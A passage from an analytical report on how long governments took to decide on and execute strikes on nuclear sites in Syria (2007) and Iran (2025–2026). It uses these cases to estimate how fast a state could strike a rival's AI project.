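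Nobody knew when Syria would load the fuel. In the spring Olmert told Bush that the reactor had to be gone by late August or early September. Israel's military planners recommended striking no later than September or October, partly to avoid fighting a war in winter. Barak's experts told him on 18 June that he had around three months. When Israel admitted to the raid in 2018, its armed forces said they had expected the reactor to start towards the end of 2007. American officials saw Syria finish the last visible work, on the pipeline and pump house, in early August. After that they thought the reactor could start at any time, although further weeks or months of testing were likely. Israel may therefore have struck anywhere from a few days to more than three months before the reactor would have started.

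Barak disputed even the deadline. He told the cabinet that a careful attack soon after the reactor started would not contaminate the river, and that if Israel had discovered a working reactor, it would have found a way to destroy it. Olmert answered that the world would then blame Israel for not acting sooner. Barak also relied on a promise from his intelligence officers that they would know for certain if time was running out. They had good reason to promise this, because they could watch Syria dig the water channels. A government trying to judge how close an AI project was to its goal might have nothing so visible to watch.

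Israel also had to strike before Syria learned that the reactor had been discovered. Israeli planners treated this as a separate deadline, according to the Middle East Forum's *Ori Wertman on the Inside Story*. Once it knew, Syria could have moved anti-aircraft weapons or a kindergarten to the site. By September at least 2,000 people knew the secret. Dagan twice warned the Friday group that it might be about to leak, and each time he wanted to attack at once. Barak talked the group out of it both times, and the secret did not leak.

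### Whether Israel could have decided in weeks

Olmert decided immediately. Of the 182 days that followed, Israel spent 41 confirming its discovery and preparing to tell the Americans, 86 waiting for Bush, and 55 arguing over the date and completing its plans. If it had never asked Washington, and had asked its air force for a quiet raid from the start, it might have struck in early May, about two months after getting proof. That estimate allows about three weeks to check the photographs and the month or so that Shkedi said his smaller plan needed.

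Israel could have moved even faster if it had accepted a greater risk of war. Shkedi told Barak that the air force had designed the large raid to be launched immediately, before preparations were complete if necessary. In a real emergency, Israel could probably have launched it within weeks of the discovery, and certainly in June.

The extra months allowed Israel to prepare a better attack. Psychologists who had studied Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, for the Israeli armed forces thought he might not retaliate if Israel kept quiet and left him free to deny that anything had happened. Israel therefore needed a small raid, far from witnesses, with no fighting on the way. Assad did not retaliate. The CIA's analysts had expected an American strike to start a war, and Hayden later told Ynetnews that Dagan had judged Assad correctly and the analysts had been wrong. It is impossible to know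 whether Assad would have shown the same restraint after the larger raid. As in 1981, Israel already had the pilots and aircraft it needed.

The United States needed even less time to prepare. Bush wrote that its air force could have destroyed the reactor "no sweat", according to AFP's *Bush says resisted Israeli pressure to bomb Syria site* (2010). His government still spent two months establishing what the building was and another 25 days deciding what to do, and then chose diplomacy.

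## The June 2025 strikes on Iran: Israel's months and Washington's nine days

In 2007 President Bush would not bomb Syria's reactor unless his intelligence agencies said that it was part of a weapons programme. In June 2025 President Trump bombed three Iranian nuclear sites although his agencies did not believe that Iran had decided to build a weapon. He did so nine days after Israel attacked Iran. Israel had begun its attack about seven months after Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered preparations. The two governments had worked on some of their plans together, but the United States moved much faster, mainly because it only had to join a war that Israel had already started.

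### Israel's path to 13 June

Israel had watched Iran's nuclear programme for decades, so the time it took to decide cannot be measured from a discovery. Iran became much less able to defend itself in the autumn of 2024, when Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah, and destroyed much of Iran's air defences in October air strikes.

On the day of the attack, Netanyahu said he had ordered the elimination of the nuclear programme in November 2024, according to Ynetnews' *Netanyahu* (2025). Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet, in *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, date a general order to prepare to October, while a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald dates the preparations from December. Israel could therefore have taken anywhere from six months to nearly eight. An Israeli official said the order followed signs of nuclear activity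 in Iran after Nasrallah's death and applied with or without American help (Israel Hayom's *This was the moment Israel decided to strike Iran without US support* (2025)).

Israel spent these months preparing. Intelligence officers listed scientists and commanders to kill, and the air force attacked air defences in Lebanon, Syria and Iraq to clear the way to Iran. Shih and colleagues report that by March senior officials were saying in private that Israel would strike by June at the latest, because Iran would have rebuilt its air defences in the second half of the year.

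Israel's deadline for striking Iran depended mostly on how long Iran would stay weak, rather than on when a reactor would be fuelled, as at Osirak and al-Kibar. Netanyahu also pointed to Iran's plans to build 300 ballistic missiles a month, which would have made retaliation far worse. General Michael Erik Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East and favoured Israel's plans, was due to retire within months, and officials in both countries wanted to act before he left.

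Israel had no clear date by which Iran would have a bomb. Kurilla told Congress that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within a week, according to CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran* (2025). But a bomb needs more than uranium, and the CIA thought Iran could build a crude one in about six months. Netanyahu acknowledged that a weapon was months or a year away. Nobody in either government claimed to know that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had given the order to build one.

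By the spring of 2025 Israeli analysts were no longer confident they would detect such an order in time, according to Ynetnews' *Operation Narnia*, which summarises an investigation by The Washington Post and the television programme Frontline. An Israeli official told Shih and colleagues that Iran might rush to build a bomb with "no way for us to notice". In the terms of the inequality, Israel feared that W alone might be longer than C. A government that believes this cannot wait for a warning and will think any delay is dangerous. But the same reasoning would have justified an attack in almost any year, so Iran's weakness better explains why Israel chose 2025.

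### A spring date, and 60 days of talks

Netanyahu first planned to strike in late April 2025. Israel's original plan combined air strikes with a commando raid on underground sites, but Israeli officers told the Americans that it would not be ready before October. Israel gave up this more ambitious plan for a bombing campaign that could begin by May, about five months sooner, according to Ynetnews' *Dramatic report*, which relays a New York Times article from that April. In 2007, by contrast, Ehud Barak had accepted a delay to get a quieter plan.

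The bombing campaign still relied heavily on American help, and Trump refused to provide it. On 7 April he told Netanyahu at the White House that he would not support an attack in May if talks with Iran made progress. He gave Iran 60 days to reach a deal, and his envoy, Steve Witkoff, began meeting Iranian officials in Oman. Netanyahu later said only that circumstances had ruled out the April date.

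Accounts differ on whether Israel then spent two months waiting. The NZ Herald's reconstruction describes a tense phone call in late May in which Trump warned Netanyahu not to attack alone. But a source told The Washington Post that reports of a rift were untrue and that both governments found them useful for hiding the planning. The refusal in April was probably real, because six weeks later American intelligence agencies were still studying Israel's preparations to work out what Netanyahu would do. They would have had less reason to do so if the two leaders had already agreed. By 12 June, however, Iran was being deceived. Trump's inner circle knew that the attack was coming, while Iran still expected a round of talks on the 15th.

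Netanyahu said he had set the exact date of the attack two weeks in advance. He told Trump on 9 June that Israel intended to go ahead, and on 12 June that it could wait no longer. Israel's first bombs fell on Tehran at about 3.21 a.m. on 13 June, just after the 60 days ran out.

If Israel had struck in late April or May as planned, it would have done so five or six months after Netanyahu's order, about as long as it took with al-Kibar. That would have been fast for a much larger operation, and it was feasible partly because Israel's pilots and spies had years of earlier work to draw on. The American talks added roughly seven weeks. Israel used some of that time to prepare. Netanyahu said he began working out the details and the element of surprise in April.

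### Washington, day by day

Trump's advisers had begun preparing before 13 June. In late May they saw intelligence that Israel was about to attack, and over the next two weeks they met several times to agree on options for the president. On 8 June General Caine and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, briefed Trump for two and a half hours at Camp David. The options ran from doing nothing, through refuelling Israeli aircraft and sharing intelligence, to sending American aircraft to bomb Iran, according to an NBC News article carried by The Hill. After speaking to Netanyahu on 9 June, Trump told advisers, "I think we might have to help him".

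Israel attacked on the evening of Thursday 12 June, Washington time. The administration's first statement stressed that the United States was not involved. By Friday morning Trump was calling the operation "excellent" in telephone interviews, and he told some confidants that he was leaning towards bombing Fordow. An adviser who spoke to him on Saturday was left convinced that he had already decided, according to The New York Times' *Shifting views and misdirection* (2025).

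But Trump still hoped for a quick deal. From the G7 summit in Canada, he worked with Turkey's president to arrange a meeting in Istanbul between American and Iranian officials, and Vice President JD Vance and Witkoff began packing. Qatari diplomats passed Iran a written American offer dated 15 June. It would have lifted all sanctions if Iran stopped supporting Hezbollah and Hamas and converted its enrichment plants to other uses. Iran rejected it.

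The Istanbul plan collapsed on Monday 16 June. Axios' *It was a headfake* explains that Iranian officials needed Khamenei's permission but could not reach him because he was hiding from assassins, and that Israeli bombing made it dangerous for them to leave the country. Israel's attack had made a deal more urgent and harder for Iran to negotiate. Before leaving Canada, Trump ordered the Pentagon to begin final planning for a strike.

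On Tuesday Trump met his security team in the White House Situation Room and asked whether the bombs would work and what could go wrong. The officers said they were sure the bombs would work, though nobody had used them in combat before. They could not rule out that Iran's retaliation would draw the United States into a long war. Trump approved the plans but held back a final order, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima as *Trump gave final go-ahead for Iran attack hours before bombs fell*.

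The statement promising a decision within two weeks came on Thursday 19 June. The New York Times calls it "almost entirely a deception", because refuelling tankers and fighters were already in position. But it also left time for diplomacy and to protect American troops in the region better. On Friday European ministers met Iran's foreign minister in Geneva, and American officials concluded that Iran would not talk to them unless Trump made Israel stop bombing, which he would not do.

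At about 5 p.m. that Friday, Trump ordered the mission to begin. At midnight, seven armed B-2s took off from Missouri and flew east with minimal radio contact. Others flew west over the Pacific as decoys, visible to flight trackers. Military planners had added the decoys partly because Trump's social media posts, including one telling everyone to leave Tehran, seemed to be revealing the attack.

The flight took 18 hours, so Trump could change his mind for most of Saturday. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called him that morning to check that the operation was still on. In the afternoon the bombers approached the point where they would go silent and nobody could recall them. Trump gave his final approval at his golf club, according to Axios, or aboard his helicopter, according to NBC News' *How Trump decided to strike Iran*. A submarine launched cruise missiles at about 5 p.m. Washington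 time, and the first bombs hit Fordow at 6.40, just under nine days after Israel's first strikes.

### When Trump decided

The accounts put Trump's decision on at least six different days. *When Trump joined the war* (Freiberg, 2025) reports that Israel's Channel 12 dated it to Wednesday 18 June. *How Trump quietly made the historic decision to strike Iran* (Liptak, Herb and Holmes, 2025) quotes allies who thought it clear by Thursday that he had made up his mind. The table counts decision time from Israel's first strikes.

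| Account | What Trump did | Decision time | Time left until the first bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ynetnews, from The Washington Post | Approved American involvement soon after Iran rejected the 15 June offer | About three days | About six days |
| To Vima, from The Wall Street Journal | Approved the plans on Tuesday 17 June, without a final order | About five days | About four days |
| Freiberg, from Channel 12 | Decided on Wednesday 18 June | About six days | About three days |
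| Liptak and colleagues, for CNN | Had made up his mind by Thursday 19 June | Up to seven days | At least two days |
| The New York Times | Ordered the mission to begin on Friday 20 June | About eight days | About 26 hours |
| Axios and NBC News | Gave the last approval on Saturday 21 June | Almost nine days | A few hours |

Most of these accounts could be true, because they describe different acts. A president can decide on Tuesday, launch the bombers on Friday and still be able to recall them on Saturday. NBC News reported that Trump ordered the plans forward on Friday without giving the final order, and a White House official told AFP that the final order went to Hegseth on Saturday (Al-Monitor's *Bluff and last minute orders* (2025)).

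The early dates rest on weaker evidence. Channel 12 named no sources for its report. An Israeli official told Axios that Trump had chosen the moment before he promised to decide within two weeks, but a senior White House official told NBC News that Trump was inclined to go ahead at that point and had not made a final decision. Axios also notes that Trump's aides like to present him as a decisive commander, which gave them a reason to say he had known all along what he would do. Trump's record is another reason for caution, since in 2019 he ordered air strikes on Iran and cancelled them at the last minute.

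Decision time is better counted as ending with Friday's order, which set the aircraft moving. That gives a decision time of just under eight days and an execution time of about 26 hours. Counting to the final order, on Saturday afternoon, would leave an execution time of only a few hours, even though the bombers had already been flying for most of a day. Anyone who used that figure to predict another strike would wrongly conclude that the United States could bomb a site on the far side of the world within an afternoon of deciding to.

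The United States took nine days on either account, so the dispute does not affect whether this strike would have met a given deadline, only how much faster it could have happened. If Trump decided on Tuesday or Wednesday, he deliberated for less than a week, and the rest went to positioning forces, protecting bases, misleading Iran and waiting for a last diplomatic opening. If he was undecided until Friday, his hesitation accounts for nearly all of the nine days, and a more determined president could have saved much of that time.

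By Monday Trump had ordered final planning, and by Thursday the plan was largely in place. If he had given that order as soon as Israel attacked, and the work had taken as long, the United States could have bombed Iran around 17 June at the earliest, roughly four or five days into the war. But Israel would then have had less time to damage Iran's air defences.

The start of the count is just as uncertain. The nine days become 13 if the count begins with the Camp David briefing, and nearly a month if it begins when advisers learned of Israel's plans and started preparing options. Vance said Trump had probably concluded by mid-May that the talks were going nowhere. At the press conference after the strike, Caine said the operation had gone from strategic planning to execution in "a matter of weeks", while Hegseth spoke of months and weeks of positioning and preparation (transcript in Iran Watch,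 *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2025).

### Why nine days was enough

Israel had already taken the step that leaders find hardest, which is starting the war. Trump had spent months trying to prevent a war with Iran, but he began to favour joining one within hours of seeing Israel's attack succeed. He could already see how Iran was responding to an attack on its nuclear sites, and its response had not stopped Israel. An American strike could still have widened the war, which was Trump's main worry, so his administration told Iran privately that the strike was a single operation and not an attempt to overthrow its government.

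The second advantage was that Israel had already attacked Iran's air defences, damaging them in October 2024 and bombing them for more than a week before the American strike. Channel 12 reported that the United States gave Israel a list of air defence sites to destroy before the bombers arrived. Caine confirmed only that the Americans had used some of Israel's "preparatory work" in choosing their approach. As far as the Pentagon knew, Iran did not fire at the bombers. Gordon notes in *Smackdown in Iran* that nobody knows whether Israel had disabled the defences, whether they could not detect stealth aircraft, or whether Iran chose not to fire. The bombers might have got through without Israel's help, but the president could order them in with more confidence after watching Israeli aircraft fly over Iran for a week.

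Trump also needed to persuade very few people. Once he was set on a strike, he narrowed the group that knew about it, and leading Democrats in Congress learned of it only afterwards. His advisers had already settled their differences about which options to show him. According to the NZ Herald, no senior official in his second administration tried to restrain him, as some had in his first.

Trump did not wait for his intelligence agencies to confirm that Iran was building a weapon either. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had testified that it was not. Trump said "I don't care what she said" and that he thought Iran was very close to having one. Ratcliffe, the CIA director, was more willing to assume that Iran would build one, comparing it to a football team that had advanced 99 yards and would surely try to score. By not asking for proof, Trump saved the weeks that Bush's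 agencies had spent on it in 2007, but he gave up a check that might have caught a mistake.

Finally, the U.S. military already had a plan and the bombs to carry it out. By mid-February 2025 Kurilla had worked with Israel to prepare three main options for Trump, one of them an American-led attack using B-2s. When Iran covered Fordow's ventilation shafts with concrete during the war, planners who had known the site for years adapted the attack within days.

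The concrete also suggests that the nine days gave Iran time to prepare. Satellites photographed trucks, apparently loading, outside Fordow's entrance days before the strike, and Gordon reports that nobody could say how much equipment or uranium Iran had moved. International inspectors later said that Iran still had about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, most of it at the three sites the United States had bombed. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years. A rival with an AI project could make better use of nine days, because it could copy a trained model to another site much more easily than Iran could move centrifuges.

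### What a first strike would lack

Israel's seven months are a better guide to a first strike than Washington's nine days. Washington joined a war already under way, after a week of Israeli bombing. A government that strikes first has to judge, before seeing the enemy fight that war, whether its aircraft will get through and how bad the retaliation will be. Even Israel's case may make a first strike look too easy, because Israel and Iran had struck each other's territory in 2024 and Israel had seen how poorly Iran's defences performed. The United States and China have no such experience of each other.

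Before a first strike, a government could have the other two advantages, a plan drawn up in peacetime and a small circle of advisers. But the small circle would be harder to justify. Trump could consult few people about a limited attack on a country that was already losing a war and had no nuclear weapons. A president considering an attack on a Chinese data centre would have to think about nuclear retaliation, and might exclude the officials best able to judge whether the AI project was dangerous.

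If two countries had already spent months covertly sabotaging each other's AI projects, as on the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder, each would know more about the other's defences and willingness to retaliate. A leader might then see an open strike as one more step in an existing conflict, and could decide on it nearly as fast as Trump did.

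## Plans, rehearsals and forces already in place

The United States could bomb Iran nine days after Israel did because it had finished most of the work long before. A strike requires knowledge of the target, a weapon that can destroy it, a plan the crews have practised, and forces close enough to carry it out. A government can acquire all four before its leader decides whether to strike, so they belong to P, the work it can do in advance.

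Plans, rehearsals and forces take very different lengths of time to put in place, and some stay usable longer than others. The type of bomb that hit Fordow took years to develop and can stay in storage until needed. The force that attacked Iran in February 2026 took about a month to assemble, and its ships could not stay at sea indefinitely.

### How long Fordow really took

Gordon reports that the first of two Defense Threat Reduction Agency officers began studying Iran's Fordow plant in 2009, three years into its construction. The officers examined everything from the mountain's geology to the ventilation and electrical systems, without knowing whether any president would use what they learned.

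The GBU-57, the 30,000-pound bomb used on Fordow, predates the work of these two officers, though General Caine's account can suggest that it began with them. Their agency had been testing early versions since 2004, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator*. The bomb first flew in 2008 and entered service in 2011, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)*. It was therefore about five years into development when the officer saw the first photographs in 2009, and needed only about two more. Fordow is thought to have started enriching uranium in late 2011, the same year the bomb was ready. If engineers had started on the bomb only in 2009 and worked at the same pace, it would not have been ready until about 2016.

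The bomb was already in service in July 2018 when the military confirmed an urgent need for a better fuze, the part that controls when the bomb explodes. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, says the new fuze makes the bomb more likely to work when planners are unsure what lies underground. The Air Force set up a "quick reaction" programme in August 2018. A B-2 tested the new fuze against a tunnel in 2020, three more test drops followed in 2021 and 2022, and two full-scale tests in 2024 checked the fuze and some fixes to the way the bomb worked with the aircraft. The urgent change therefore took about two years to reach a realistic test and about six to finish.

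The engineers built a test site that resembled Fordow and carried out hundreds of test shots. Caine said that they had secretly used more supercomputer time than anyone else in the country. Because of this work, officers could assure Trump in June 2025 that a bomb nobody had used in combat would succeed.

The "15 years" is therefore a poor estimate of how long a government needs to prepare from nothing. It is too long because the United States could probably have attacked much earlier with the original bomb, though with less confidence, but it also leaves out the first five years of work on the bomb, before anyone assigned the officer to Fordow. The case does show that a government cannot produce a new kind of weapon after the warning arrives, unless the warning comes years ahead.

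### Preparing the raids of 1981 and 2007

Israel could destroy the reactors at Osirak and al-Kibar with existing bombs because neither was deep inside a mountain. Once it had suitable aircraft, planning and practice took months.

The aircraft were the main constraint on Israel's 1981 strike. The defence minister had asked for long-range practice three years before the first F-16s arrived, so pilots could start training for the distance before they had a date, a final plan or the right aeroplane. The government first set the strike for about four months after the F-16s came, evidently thinking this was enough time to prepare crews in a new aircraft. Because of postponements, the crews had another seven months.

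In 2007 Israel had the crews and aircraft from the start but lacked a plan that its new defence minister, Ehud Barak, would accept. It carried out a smaller raid 11 weeks after he took office, though the air force had expected to need little more than a month. A skilled air force probably needs a month or two to plan a new raid on a building it can already reach and destroy.

A government can do much of its preparation for a strike before it has chosen a target, because long flights, refuelling and evading radar are similar from one raid to the next. The final preparations have to wait for details of the target, such as the concrete that Iran poured over Fordow's ventilation shafts during the war.

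### A month to move the forces

In December 2025 Netanyahu visited Trump in Florida and asked him to approve an Israeli attack on Iran's missile sites in the coming months. Within about two months the request had grown into a joint war to overthrow Iran's leaders, according to *All the President's men*, a New York Times reconstruction by Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues. The war was preventive by the older definition. After it began, officials told congressional staff that American intelligence had not suggested Iran was preparing to attack the United States first, according to Newsday (2026).

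Trump first threatened to strike Iran in mid-January, in support of Iranians protesting against their government. The Pentagon was not ready to fight a long war. It had no aircraft carriers in the region, its fighter squadrons were in Europe and the United States, and the bases that housed about 40,000 American troops were short of air defences. Israel needed time to add to its stock of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles. On 14 January Netanyahu asked Trump to wait until later in the month, and Trump agreed.

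By late January Iran had crushed the protests, and the United States had missed its chance to support them with an attack, at least partly because American and Israeli forces were not ready. The United States could presumably have sent B-2s from Missouri, as it had in 2025, but its troops in the region would have been badly exposed when Iran hit back. Much of the build-up that followed was meant to protect American forces and sustain a war for weeks, which takes far more than a single raid does.

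| Date | Decisions | Forces |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Netanyahu asks Trump to approve an Israeli attack | Israel still lacks the defences it wants |
| 14 January 2026 | Trump agrees to wait | The United States has no carriers in the region |
| Late January | The military gives Trump a wider range of options | Two carriers, a dozen supporting ships and many aircraft head for the Middle East |
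| 11 February | Trump and Netanyahu discuss possible dates | The build-up is nearly complete |
| 18 February | Trump's advisers compare a limited strike with a large campaign | The force can fight for several weeks |
| 26 February | Trump says "I think we need to do it" | More aircraft are still on their way |
| 27 February, 3:38 p.m. Eastern | Trump gives the order | Crews rehearse once more and load the last weapons |
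| 28 February, 1:15 a.m. Eastern | | The attack begins |

The attack came 45 days after Netanyahu's call of 14 January. Moving the forces took roughly the first month. They then stood ready for about two weeks while Trump's envoys negotiated and his advisers argued over how large the attack should be.

The most important of these arguments began on 11 February, when Netanyahu spent nearly three hours at the White House. He told Trump that Iran was vulnerable and that a joint attack could cripple its missile programme and perhaps bring down its government. The News' *How the US entered war with Iran* (2026), which summarises a later New York Times account, reports that American intelligence officials reviewed his proposals the next day. They thought that killing Iran's leaders and damaging its forces was feasible, but that hopes of regime change were unrealistic. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director,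 called those hopes "farcical". In 2007 the CIA had taken two months to check Israel's evidence about a single building in Syria. The 2026 review was much quicker, partly because officials were already familiar with Iran and partly because they were judging a proposal rather than trying to identify a secret reactor.

On 18 February Caine presented options ranging from a limited strike to pressure Iran in the negotiations to a campaign to topple its government. He warned that the campaign could kill many Americans, destabilise the region and use up scarce munitions. Trump had been leaning towards a small strike, with a bigger one to follow if Iran did not give up enriching uranium. Vice President JD Vance had doubts about attacking at all but argued that if the United States did attack, it should "go big and go fast". In the following days more officials came to support attacking Iran's leaders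 as well as its missiles and nuclear sites.

The last talks took place in Geneva on 26 February. Iran proposed levels of future enrichment, the Americans insisted on no enrichment, and Trump's envoys told him they did not expect a deal. He made up his mind at a meeting in the Situation Room that day.

Observers disagree about whether the talks could have prevented the war. Senator Lindsey Graham, who wanted an attack, thought that Trump had sincerely tried diplomacy first. Barbara Leaf, a former senior diplomat, thought that he had been heading for war all along, because during the talks he sent a second carrier group, which he did not need for bargaining. Mazzetti and colleagues conclude that the talks gave Trump time to complete the build-up. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the six weeks he needed to decide. If Leaf is right, he needed very little, and most of the delay came from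 moving ships into place.

Having forces in place also let the two governments choose when to attack. They discussed attacking on Wednesday 25 February, moved the date to Thursday night to allow for the Geneva talks, and then to Friday. The CIA, which had tracked Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, for months, learned that he would be at his compound in Tehran on Saturday morning, where other senior leaders were due to meet. Unlike intelligence about a building such as Fordow, which can stay useful for years, this would be useless by the afternoon, so only a government with forces already within reach could have acted on it.

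### From the order to the attack

At 3:38 p.m. on 27 February, Trump ordered the attack on Iran that the United States called "Epic Fury," adding "No aborts." The attack began at 1:15 a.m. the next day, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (2026).

Trump gave the order at 3:38 p.m. while in the air. That must be Eastern time, because Newsday's timeline has him landing in Texas at 4:03 p.m. Eastern. Texas is an hour behind Washington, so if 3:38 were Texas time, he would already have been on the ground for 35 minutes. Washington Examiner's *How the Iran conflict was launched* (2026) gives the start in Tehran as 9:45 a.m., which is 1:15 a.m. in Washington, eight and a half hours behind.

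The time from the order to the attack was therefore nine hours and 37 minutes. It may have been slightly longer, because the Washington Examiner describes 1:15 as when more than 100 aircraft took off. In June 2025 the same interval was about 26 hours, including the bombers' 18-hour flight from Missouri. B-2s took part in 2026 too, but if they again flew from Missouri, they must have left before the order or arrived well after the first wave.

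During these ten hours, air defence crews got ready, pilots went through their missions one last time, and the carriers moved towards their launch points. The forces might have needed less time, since the attackers had chosen Saturday morning to catch Iran's leaders together. But the order came only after weeks of moving ships and aircraft, and it would be a mistake to expect a government that had not done this to strike within ten hours.

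The attack also began before the build-up was finished. Caine said two days later that more fighter aircraft were still arriving because it took time to get them there. A government short of time can begin with the forces it has and reinforce them later, if it is willing to take the extra risk.

### Ready forces and no order

The war did not end as Trump had expected. Iran attacked Israel and America's allies in the Gulf and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for a fifth of the world's traded oil. After a ceasefire in April, American forces stayed close enough to resume the attack, and Trump repeatedly said they would.

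ABC News' *7 times Trump said he'd launch devastating strikes on Iran* (2026) counts seven threats that Trump made between 21 March and the beginning of August and did not carry out. The Associated Press' *Iran déjà vu* (2026) describes them as a bargaining tactic: he threatens severe damage, then announces progress in the talks. Trump may never have intended to carry out most of these threats, so they are weak evidence of hesitation.

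The cancelled strikes of 11 June are better evidence. Eichner (2026), citing NBC, reports in *US military was 3 hours from Iran strike when Trump announced deal* that American forces had received the order and were three hours from attacking when Trump announced that Iran had agreed to a deal. The Navy had changed its flying schedule for the day and prepared the munitions. Trump had also threatened to seize Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export terminal, but officials said they did not intend to carry out any such operation. His sudden cancellation surprised them more than his threats had.

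Nobody can be sure that a leader's order is final until the weapons land. The agreement Trump announced soon failed. On 1 August, the day after threatening another large attack, he called it off, saying Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states had asked for more time.

Israel's armed forces prepared a multi-day operation against Iran for the weekend of 10 October, but Trump blocked it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump blocked Netanyahu's planned October offensive against Iran*. Ynetnews' *'Within 96 hours'* (2026) explains that Israel accepted the delay partly because it depended on American missile defences. Israel had the aircraft and the plan but not enough interceptors to handle Iran's retaliation on its own.

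On 26 October CNN's *US has plans for major Iran strikes if Trump chooses* (2026) reported that American forces could begin a major attack "within 96 hours" of an order and already had enough forces in the region. That is about ten times as long as the interval in February, probably because the crews in February were waiting for an attack whose date was already close, whereas in October the order itself would have started the final preparations. The 96 hours are an upper limit, so the forces might have needed less time.

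Some of the officials who spoke to CNN thought that the order would eventually come. But by 5 December, 40 days after the report, no such attack had taken place. Trump had put off the decision until the new year, telling Barak Ravid that he was "not rushing into any decision". Ravid (2026) points out in *Trump to Axios* that Trump's word may not be reliable, because on the eve of the February war he also denied having made a decision.

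Israel was "a step away" from attacking Iran at the end of November, a regional security official told the Associated Press (*Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week*, 2026). Netanyahu offered to attack without the United States if it would help defend Israel afterwards, but the Trump administration discouraged him. His office called the report "fake news", according to Stephen N R in *Israel was 'a step away' from attacking Iran*. The war was still unresolved on 5 December (ABC News, *Trump uses Reagan Library speech to defend a foreign policy*, 2026).

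In terms of the inequality, the United States had finished P and cut E to four days, but L had lasted at least 40 days with no end in sight. This supports the view that reluctance matters more than speed. Trump faced congressional elections and then a hostile Congress, and European and Gulf governments feared attacks on energy supplies. American officials wanted to know who would govern Israel, where Netanyahu's coalition had lost its majority in October. These were the reasons given for waiting, and none concerned whether the forces were ready.

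But we can't infer from the 40 days how long Trump would take in an emergency. He had no firm deadline, and a naval blockade was putting pressure on Iran while he waited. Netanyahu warned that Iran was developing chemical weapons, but Trump doubted that the danger was immediate. In February, Trump had gone from the final meeting to the attack in less than two days. A leader who feared that a chance was about to disappear for good would probably act more as Trump did in February than as he did in November.

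Military planners can work out how to hit a target years in advance, but a leader also needs to judge how the enemy will respond, and that changes with the enemy's weapons and leaders. Ravid reports that in November the White House was still asking the Pentagon and intelligence experts how Iran would respond to each of the strikes the military had prepared, and whether any of them would avoid devastating retaliation against oil and gas facilities in the Gulf. Even when advisers give good warnings in time, the leader may not listen. Caine told Trump in February that the Strait of Hormuz would be hard to secure, but Trump thought the war would be over quickly.

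### What waiting does to readiness

Forces kept ready for months become less useful. The carrier *Abraham Lincoln*, which took part in the February attack, reached port in Thailand on 2 September after 268 days at sea, according to a Ynetnews photo caption. By August the United States was running low on some munitions. Officials told CNN in October that Iran's forces had become more familiar with American tactics, which would make it harder to destroy all the intended targets.

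Waiting with forces in place can also provoke the other side. Stephen N R reports that in December Israeli security officials worried that Iran would mistake Israel's preparations for an imminent attack and strike first. Some Democrats in Congress saw a similar danger in February, after Secretary of State Marco Rubio told them that Iran would attack American bases whether Israel or the United States struck first, so the two might as well act together. The Democrats thought this was circular, because the American build-up was itself a reason for Iran to attack.

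A government that wants to be able to strike quickly can keep its bombs and its studies of the target at home for years at little risk. But ships and aircraft near a rival's borders wear out, cost money and alarm the rival, so a government will probably move them there only once it is already worried. A month of moving forces into position, like the one the United States spent in early 2026, may then come after the warning and would count towards the time it takes to respond.

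### Whether it is safer to decide in advance

Preparing early might also lead to better decisions. Burak Oktenli argues this in *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary for the British defence research institute RUSI. The commentary compares the bombing of Fordow in 2025 with the opening of the war in 2026.

Oktenli argues that people made the difficult choices for the Fordow strike slowly. Engineers and planners spent several years working out which bombs to use and how many, and testing their answers, so the pilots could follow a set plan instead of making those choices themselves. Oktenli distinguishes this from giving a commander permission in advance to use force as he sees fit.

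The attack of February 2026 was much faster and larger. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, said that with AI tools, work that used to take hours or days took seconds. On the first day an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. Preliminary findings from the American military's investigation indicate that the targeting data was about nine years out of date. The building had once been part of the military compound next door but had since become a school.

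Oktenli blames the speed of the process, which left no point at which anyone had to ask whether the information was still correct. Oktenli concedes that part of the difference arose because Fordow was easier, as one of a few fixed sites that analysts had watched for years, but replies that the school was not hard to identify and that nobody was required to check. Oktenli also agrees that armed forces cannot script every operation, and asks only that every attack, however fast, include a point at which someone validates the data, and that others be able to inspect the decision later.

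That recommendation is sensible, but the evidence that AI was at fault at Minab is weak. The preliminary findings, as Oktenli reports them, concern old data and do not establish that people working more slowly would have noticed the mistake. Oktenli acknowledges that the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of bad information, long before it had such AI tools.

The case is also evidence against deciding in advance. Someone had presumably marked the building as a military target years before, when that was correct, and nobody checked it again. The error came from trusting this old preparation during a fast attack. Even at Fordow, which planners had watched continuously, they knew the building much better than they knew what Iran had removed from it in the last few days.

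A government therefore cannot finish all of P before a warning. It has to repeat some of the checking just before it attacks, and this should take longer the older its information is. Planners who had followed Fordow for years could do it in days. Checking would be harder for an AI project, because its owners could move the work to another building without changing anything visible by satellite.

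## What domestic law requires before a strike

Laws that require a government to get approval for an attack have seldom delayed a first strike. The American and Chinese constitutions give the legislature a say over war, and Israeli law requires a vote of ministers. In practice, the American rules apply mostly to what happens after the first strike. If a president did have to win a vote in Congress before attacking a rival's AI project, the debate could take weeks and would warn the rival.

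### When an American president may act alone

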